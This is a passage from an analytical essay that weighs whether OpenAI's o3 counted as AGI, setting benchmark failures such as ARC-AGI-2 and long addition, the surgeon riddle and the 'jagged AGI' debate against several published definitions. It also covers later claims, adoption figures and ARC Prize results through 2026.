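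A fairer comparison, which Cowen did not report, would have given o3 and human experts the same questions, with judges who checked the sources and didn't know who wrote each answer. His examples are good evidence that o3 could write impressively about very different subjects, but weak evidence that its answers were true. They are also not evidence of how well o3 could do work other than answering questions, such as running a project for a week or learning a new skill on the job.

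### The tests that o3 failed

The critics chose their questions as well, and they looked where they expected language models to fail.

Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, asked o3 to add pairs of long numbers, each from 40 to 100 digits in steps of ten. Mowshowitz reproduces the design, which had ten random sums for each of the 49 combinations of lengths. o3 got about 87% of the 490 sums right. Marcus called this far inferior to the countless ordinary programs that would score 100%.

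Tests of other models support this result. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models sums with numbers of up to 100 digits. All of those working without code, including GPT-5, lost accuracy as the numbers got longer. The tests did not include o3. Most of GPT-5's errors came from lining up the columns wrongly or getting a borderline carry wrong. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them. So part of the problem lies in how the model receives numbers, and need not reflect a failure to learn how addition works.

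Running code removed most of the errors. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro use Python, it made mistakes only when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

Mowshowitz therefore wondered why o3 hadn't used Python for Fraser's sums. Typing 490 sums into ChatGPT would be tedious, so Fraser may have sent them through the API, where o3 had no built-in Python at launch. In that case, he tested o3 without the feature that most set it apart. If o3 did have Python and didn't use it, the failure is more serious, because OpenAI had trained the model to use tools when it needed them.

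Either way, people are bad at this too. If o3's errors were independent, a score of 87% means roughly one mistake for every 400 columns of digits, which is probably a lower error rate than most people manage with pencil and paper. The score is poor for software, but it is weak evidence that o3 fell short of humans.

Ethan Mollick's *On Jagged AGI* (2025) used a riddle that comes closer to ordinary understanding. Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about using AI, credited the idea to Fraser and Riley Goodside. The riddle asks how it is possible that a boy arrives at hospital after a car accident and the surgeon says that he or she *can* operate on him. Nothing about this needs explaining, but o3 insisted that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a much older riddle, in which the father has died and the surgeon *can't* operate because the boy is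 the surgeon's son.

In the comments on Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, several readers admitted that they had made the same mistake and taken "can" for a typo. One added that o3 corrected itself on a second try. Another thought the best response to a suspected typo was to ask what the user meant, which o3 didn't do.

Marcus argued that models make such errors because they do well when a prompt closely resembles many examples in their training data, but often fail when it differs in some subtle way. The surgeon riddle, which o3 got wrong, fits this explanation. A test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which Mowshowitz quotes, fits it less well. Piper shows models a complicated chess position with the words "mate in one", although the position contains no such mate. Models have trained on huge numbers of chess puzzles in which the promised mate exists, so they tend to invent one. o4-mini,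 at its high setting, reasoned for nearly eight minutes and became the first model to get Piper's puzzle right, so longer reasoning could sometimes overcome a familiar pattern.

o3 fell furthest short on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, where it scored about 3%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter on Milan's *AGI considered harmful* wrote that human-level performance on ARC-AGI-2 was necessary for AGI, though not sufficient. After ARC Prize published o3's scores on 22 April, a separate forum post treated them as conclusive disproof of Cowen's claim, since people average 60%.

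If the premise is right, the conclusion follows. The puzzle results are much better evidence than a riddle, because o3 failed almost all of a large set and no supposed typo affected the result. The premise still needs defending. ARC Prize deliberately looks for gaps between people and AI, so o3's score shows an unusually wide one. The best defence is that the puzzles test whether a system can handle unfamiliar problems instead of relying on memory, which does seem close to what "general" should mean.

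The post's other example was weaker. Its author played hangman with o4-mini, which answered that its secret word contained no B and then revealed the word as "butterfly". Another user tried the same prompt and the game went fine. Whether o4-mini could play hangman depends on whether one success is enough or it has to succeed every time.

### Jagged AGI

Mollick wanted a description that covered both the riddle and what had impressed him. A little over a year after asking GPT-4 for cheese shop slogans, he gave o3 a longer version of the task in a single prompt. It had to write 20 slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, choose the best, build financial and marketing plans, study the competition, design a logo and mock up a website with suitable cheeses. o3 did all of this in under two minutes, searching the web and writing code as it worked. Mollick stressed that his instructions were vague and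 that the task needed common sense. But he didn't report checking whether the financial plan was sound, so the example shows range and speed more than quality.

Mollick called the result "jagged AGI". In the passage, which Willison (2025) quoted, he described o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to find out where the models worked. He wrote that he really didn't know whether they were AGI without the qualifier "jagged". Marcus had presented an earlier comment of Mollick's as an acknowledgement that o3 wasn't really AGI, which went further than Mollick did.

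In that earlier comment, Mollick had argued that if any failure is enough to deny a system the AGI label, people might have to wait for superintelligence, because only then would AI definitively outperform all humans at all tasks. But a system could match an ordinary adult at every cognitive task without beating the best specialist at any of them. o3 achieved expert-level results in some fields but failed puzzles that ordinary adults solve, so a critic can reject it on those grounds without demanding superintelligence.

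A single failure on an easy task shows that o3 wasn't AGI if AGI means AI that can do every cognitive task a human can, and if the failure is a lasting one. It doesn't refute what Cowen was claiming by 17 April, because he had already admitted that simple questions could trick o3. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

It seems more useful to ask whether a failure persists on a second try and with access to tools, and how much other work it affects. By that standard the long sums and the riddle are minor. ARC-AGI-2 is a more serious problem for Cowen's claim. The invented facts may be the worst, because they turned up in just the kind of research answer he admired, and search didn't prevent them, since the one about chicken coops came with a link.

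Other people didn't think the label was worth arguing over. In New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Bill Benzon was willing to believe that o3 performed spectacularly, even after applying a "fanboy discount" to Cowen's enthusiasm. He cared more about how language models work. He had expected people to understand that before anyone built AGI, so accepting Cowen's claim would have meant admitting he was wrong. He also predicted that no machine would have profound thoughts until it was comfortable dealing with the physical world, though he said he couldn't quite explain why. Neither point is much of an argument against o3 being AGI. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists understood heat, and most of the people arguing about o3 had cognitive work in mind.

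Milan thought the term AGI was too vague to be useful, because AI was already superhuman at many things and far below humans at many others. The post includes an analogy from a correspondent, Andrew Conner, who imagined people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines turned out to be far better than people at digging holes, about equal at washing dishes, and still barely able to make most clothes. They didn't overtake humans at mechanical work in general on any particular day, and on this view AI wouldn't become AGI on a particular day either. Conner still thought it would be meaningful to say that AI was better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, but he expected the change to be so blurry that people might not notice when it happened.

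The commenter who had cited ARC-AGI-2 also proposed a more practical test: whether AI could fully replace a journalist, a research assistant or a paralegal, with no more supervision than a person would need. This would tell us more than Bolaño or 100-digit sums, because a real job includes many tasks that neither Cowen nor his critics picked. The commenter was certain that o3 would fail, but didn't cite anyone who had tried it.

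## The claim against definitions of AGI and later events

o3 fell short of the main definitions of AGI in use in April 2025. The one partial exception is a scale from Google DeepMind whose lowest level is "Emerging AGI", and the scale's authors had already put the 2023 version of ChatGPT on that level.

Anyone who wanted to check Cowen's claim at the time had four well-known definitions to choose from:

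- Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who brought the term into use with Peter Voss in the early 2000s, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), grade a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it covers. Legg is one of the authors.
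- François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Hendrycks, Gary Marcus and colleagues, added a fifth definition. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it provides a way to score AI systems against that standard.

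| Definition | What o3 needed to do | Most relevant evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, Goertzel and Voss | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Good answers on a huge range of subjects, but about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where people average 60% | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Work autonomously and beat people at most paid work | Half of software tasks that take a person about 90 minutes | No |
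| *Levels of AGI*, "Emerging" | Match an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Broad question answering, maths and coding | Yes, like ChatGPT in 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most of those tasks | Top 1% in programming contests, but little evidence on most other work | Probably not |
| Chollet | Learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | About 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | No |
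| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | No score for o3, but GPT-5 got 57% four months later | Almost certainly not |

### How close o3 came

The word "typically" makes Legg's definition fairly favorable to Cowen's claim, because a system doesn't have to beat specialists or add 100-digit numbers without error. If ordinary cognitive work consisted only of answering questions, the case for o3 would have been strong. But people also remember what happened last week, get better at a job by doing it and work out how unfamiliar things operate. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and a co-author stressed that an AGI must keep acquiring knowledge and skills as it operates. ChatGPT could give o3 notes from earlier conversations, but repeating a task didn't change the model OpenAI had trained.

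OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard. Economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing, so on a literal reading no model without a body could qualify. o3 fell far short even on office work. It failed half of all 90-minute tasks in METR's tests. An employee with that failure rate would need someone to check everything, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's phrase "highly autonomous".

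The DeepMind scale is the most useful for assessing Cowen's claim, because he argued from both the quality and the range of o3's answers. Above Emerging, its levels are Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the top 10%), Virtuoso (the top 1%) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A system can reach any of these on a narrow task or across a wide range of tasks. In contest programming, a narrow task, o3 was a Virtuoso. Its general level depends on how well it does at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues considered Competent AGI the closest match to many earlier ideas of AGI, and wrote in 2023 that no system had reached it.

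"Levels of AGI" gives no fixed list of tasks, so o3's level is open to argument. A list full of research questions, maths and coding could put it at Competent or higher. Adding travel bookings, week-long projects and learning new software on the job would lower its rating. The best argument for Cowen's claim is that o3's answers, which Mowshowitz called "workmanlike", are roughly what a median skilled adult produces, but this argument covers only one kind of task.

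Morris and colleagues do support Cowen on another point. They wrote that whether a system is AGI should depend on its abilities, regardless of whether anyone has put it to use. AGI that changes little at first is therefore possible on their scale.

Chollet's definition makes most of o3's best results irrelevant to whether it was AGI. If two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five rounds and the other after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much better at learning. A high maths score from a model trained on enormous amounts of maths does little to show how well the model learns. ARC-AGI therefore uses unfamiliar puzzles that need almost no outside knowledge.

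In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued that reasoning models could reliably automate a task if their training data covered the subject and there was a way to check the answers. Competition maths meets both conditions. On this view, the unevenness that Mollick called jagged has a pattern. Chollet and his colleagues credited reasoning models with some real ability to handle new problems, but thought it was still tied to what the models already knew, in a way that human reasoning isn't.

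Under this definition, a system that could do every human job but needed ten times as much practice as a person to learn each one would not be AGI, though most people would surely call it that. o3 wasn't such a system, so this objection to the definition doesn't support Cowen's claim, but it is a reason not to rely on ARC-AGI alone to settle the question.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

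o3 came out between those two models, so a score somewhere between theirs seems likely. Search might not have helped it much. Hendrycks and colleagues treat looking things up as a workaround that can hide unreliable recall, and o3's recall was certainly unreliable. That seems harsh as a judgement of usefulness, since people look things up too, but it is reasonable in a test of what the model can do by itself.

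The equal weights are a choice, and speed hardly seems as important as reasoning, but no plausible change to them would bring o3 to 100%. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done, because a system that can't form lasting memories may be unable to do many jobs at all.

### What Cowen and Mollick said later

In a July 2025 interview, Cowen still argued that AGI already existed by the original definition, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025). In the summary, that definition requires a machine to pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) and match human experts on intellectual tasks. He used o3 and o3-pro every day and rated them above a specialist human guide for research and travel planning.

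This is more specific than "I know it when I see it", but it isn't the definition that Legg and Goertzel had in mind. The Turing test is half a century older than the term AGI. A machine can also pass for human in conversation without being able to hold a job. Matching experts is a higher standard than doing what people typically do, and it raises the question of which intellectual tasks count.

Mollick, who had been undecided in April 2025, suggested on 24 March 2026 that everyone retroactively agree with Cowen that o3 was AGI. He argued that this would end a tiresome argument and teach people that AGI does not transform society by itself. Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026) reported his suggestion but mistook o3 for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

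That is a proposal about how to use a word, and it adds no evidence about what o3 could do. The label also affects what we can conclude from the year that followed. If o3 was AGI, then AGI arrived and daily life went on much as before. If it wasn't, we learn only that a very useful but unreliable model didn't transform society, which is much less surprising. People who call o3 AGI for convenience can't then use that label to predict what a system that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would do.

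### Other dates for AGI

Several prominent people who believe that AGI has arrived picked later systems as the threshold or declined to pick a date. If April 2025 had been an obvious threshold, people with that belief should tend to date AGI's arrival to about then.

The investment firm Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" in its essay *2026*, published early that year. It listed three ingredients: knowledge, which arrived with ChatGPT in 2022; reasoning, which arrived with o1 in late 2024; and working through a long task by trial and error, which coding agents had achieved only in the previous few weeks. Sequoia's example is an agent that spends 31 minutes looking for someone to fill a job, dropping one line of search after another until it settles on a single candidate.

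o3 doesn't appear in that history, although its tool use was already a shorter version of the same thing. By Sequoia's loose definition it is hard to say why 31 minutes of this is AGI and three minutes isn't. Sequoia also has money in AI companies and was encouraging founders to build on agents, so its choice of date deserves some caution.

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) agreed in January that AGI was here, but wrote that nobody will ever know exactly when it arrived or which company's model reached it first.

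OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dated AGI later still. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide for themselves, much as Cowen had. Brockman had an obvious reason to attach the milestone to a product he was launching. Still, his remark is awkward for Cowen's date, because the president of the company that made o3 was pointing to a model released almost 17 months later.

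These disagreements don't prove Cowen wrong, since he could have noticed AGI before everyone else. But they fit better with gradual progress, where people draw the line for AGI based on whatever impresses them. Cowen was impressed by the quality of o3's answers, and Sequoia by how long an agent could keep working.

### Whether adoption was slow

Cowen's prediction that people would take a long time to use AGI properly looks right so far, and it is easier to check than his claim that o3 was AGI.

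In May 2026 he estimated that 40% to 50% of the US economy, including government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, would be "very slow to adjust", Fortune (2026) reported. He still forecast an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. He asked his audience, "How much of our society is really efficient?" and gave the example of universities, which he said were busy trying to stop students from using AI to cheat on tasks they would no longer have to do in a few years.

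The slow sectors don't fully explain Cowen's forecast. Even if AI added nothing to growth in half of the economy, the other half would need to grow only one percentage point faster to reach his figure. He must expect modest gains in the faster half too. One reason he gave in July 2025 was that most jobs involve the physical world, where robots were still far from ready.

Some work has nevertheless changed quickly. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026) summarises an interview in which Cowen described a country singer whose income fell to zero in 2025 because songwriters had switched to AI samples. No regulator or university committee obstructed the switch.

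The wider figures show plenty of use and much smaller effects:

- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%.
- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share was flat.
- A paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research put the share of US workers using AI on the job at 43%, with time savings of 2.3%, according to Best Practice AI's *Daily Brief* (2026). In a 40-hour week, 2.3% is about 55 minutes.

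Reasoning models spread slowly at first. Chollet and colleagues cite Sam Altman's figure that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. They expected the technology available at the start of 2026 to take another five to ten years to spread, even among businesses alone.

It is too early to test the growth forecast. US growth often moves by more than half a point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect after 20 months.

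Slow adoption also doesn't help much in deciding whether o3 was AGI. Cowen blames institutions, but a sceptic can reply that companies held back because the models made too many mistakes. Under either explanation, software firms would move first, because they have fewer rules to get around and AI is unusually good at their work. McKinsey's flat figure slightly favours Cowen's explanation. Models improved enormously between 2025 and 2026, so if their quality had been the main obstacle, more companies should have seen an effect on profits. But this evidence is weak, because companies may need a year or two to profit from a better model.

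### ARC-AGI since o3

The benchmark that critics used against Cowen in April 2025 is now largely solved. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen's system had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Three other teams also passed 85%. Less than 20 months earlier, o3 had scored about 3% on a different hidden set of puzzles from the same benchmark.

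Chen's score came from an entry built for these puzzles, not from a commercial chatbot. Entries had to run without internet access, so ARC Prize's rules excluded systems such as GPT and Claude that run on their makers' servers. Teams also had to publish their code.

A later system's success doesn't change o3's score, so anyone who thinks that human-level performance on ARC-AGI-2 is necessary for AGI can still say that o3 wasn't AGI. But the newer results make it harder to treat the puzzles as a test of general ability, because very narrow programs did well on them. Chollet and colleagues report that in 2025 a network called the Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), got 8% on ARC-AGI-2. That is more than double o3's score, though the network couldn't answer any of Cowen's questions. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained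 from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

The low score was good evidence that o3 handled unfamiliar puzzles badly, though scoring well would not have shown that it was AGI. The speed of the improvement also suggests that o3's failure did not reflect a permanent limit of AI.

A model's score also depends on how testers run it. Chollet and colleagues describe software from the company Poetiq that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The model's score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Similar software might have helped o3, though o3 started from a far lower score.

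ARC Prize had moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model's score as 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is much closer to Chollet's idea of learning efficiently than anything o3 did.

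Even so, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as Information Age reported. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world work. He had been similarly unconvinced by o3, so his verdict alone is weak evidence of how far AI had come. ARC Prize's caution is more informative, because the model had just scored nearly perfectly on the foundation's own test. If 99.9% on the harder games doesn't establish AGI by the foundation's standard, o3's 53% on the original puzzles was far from enough.
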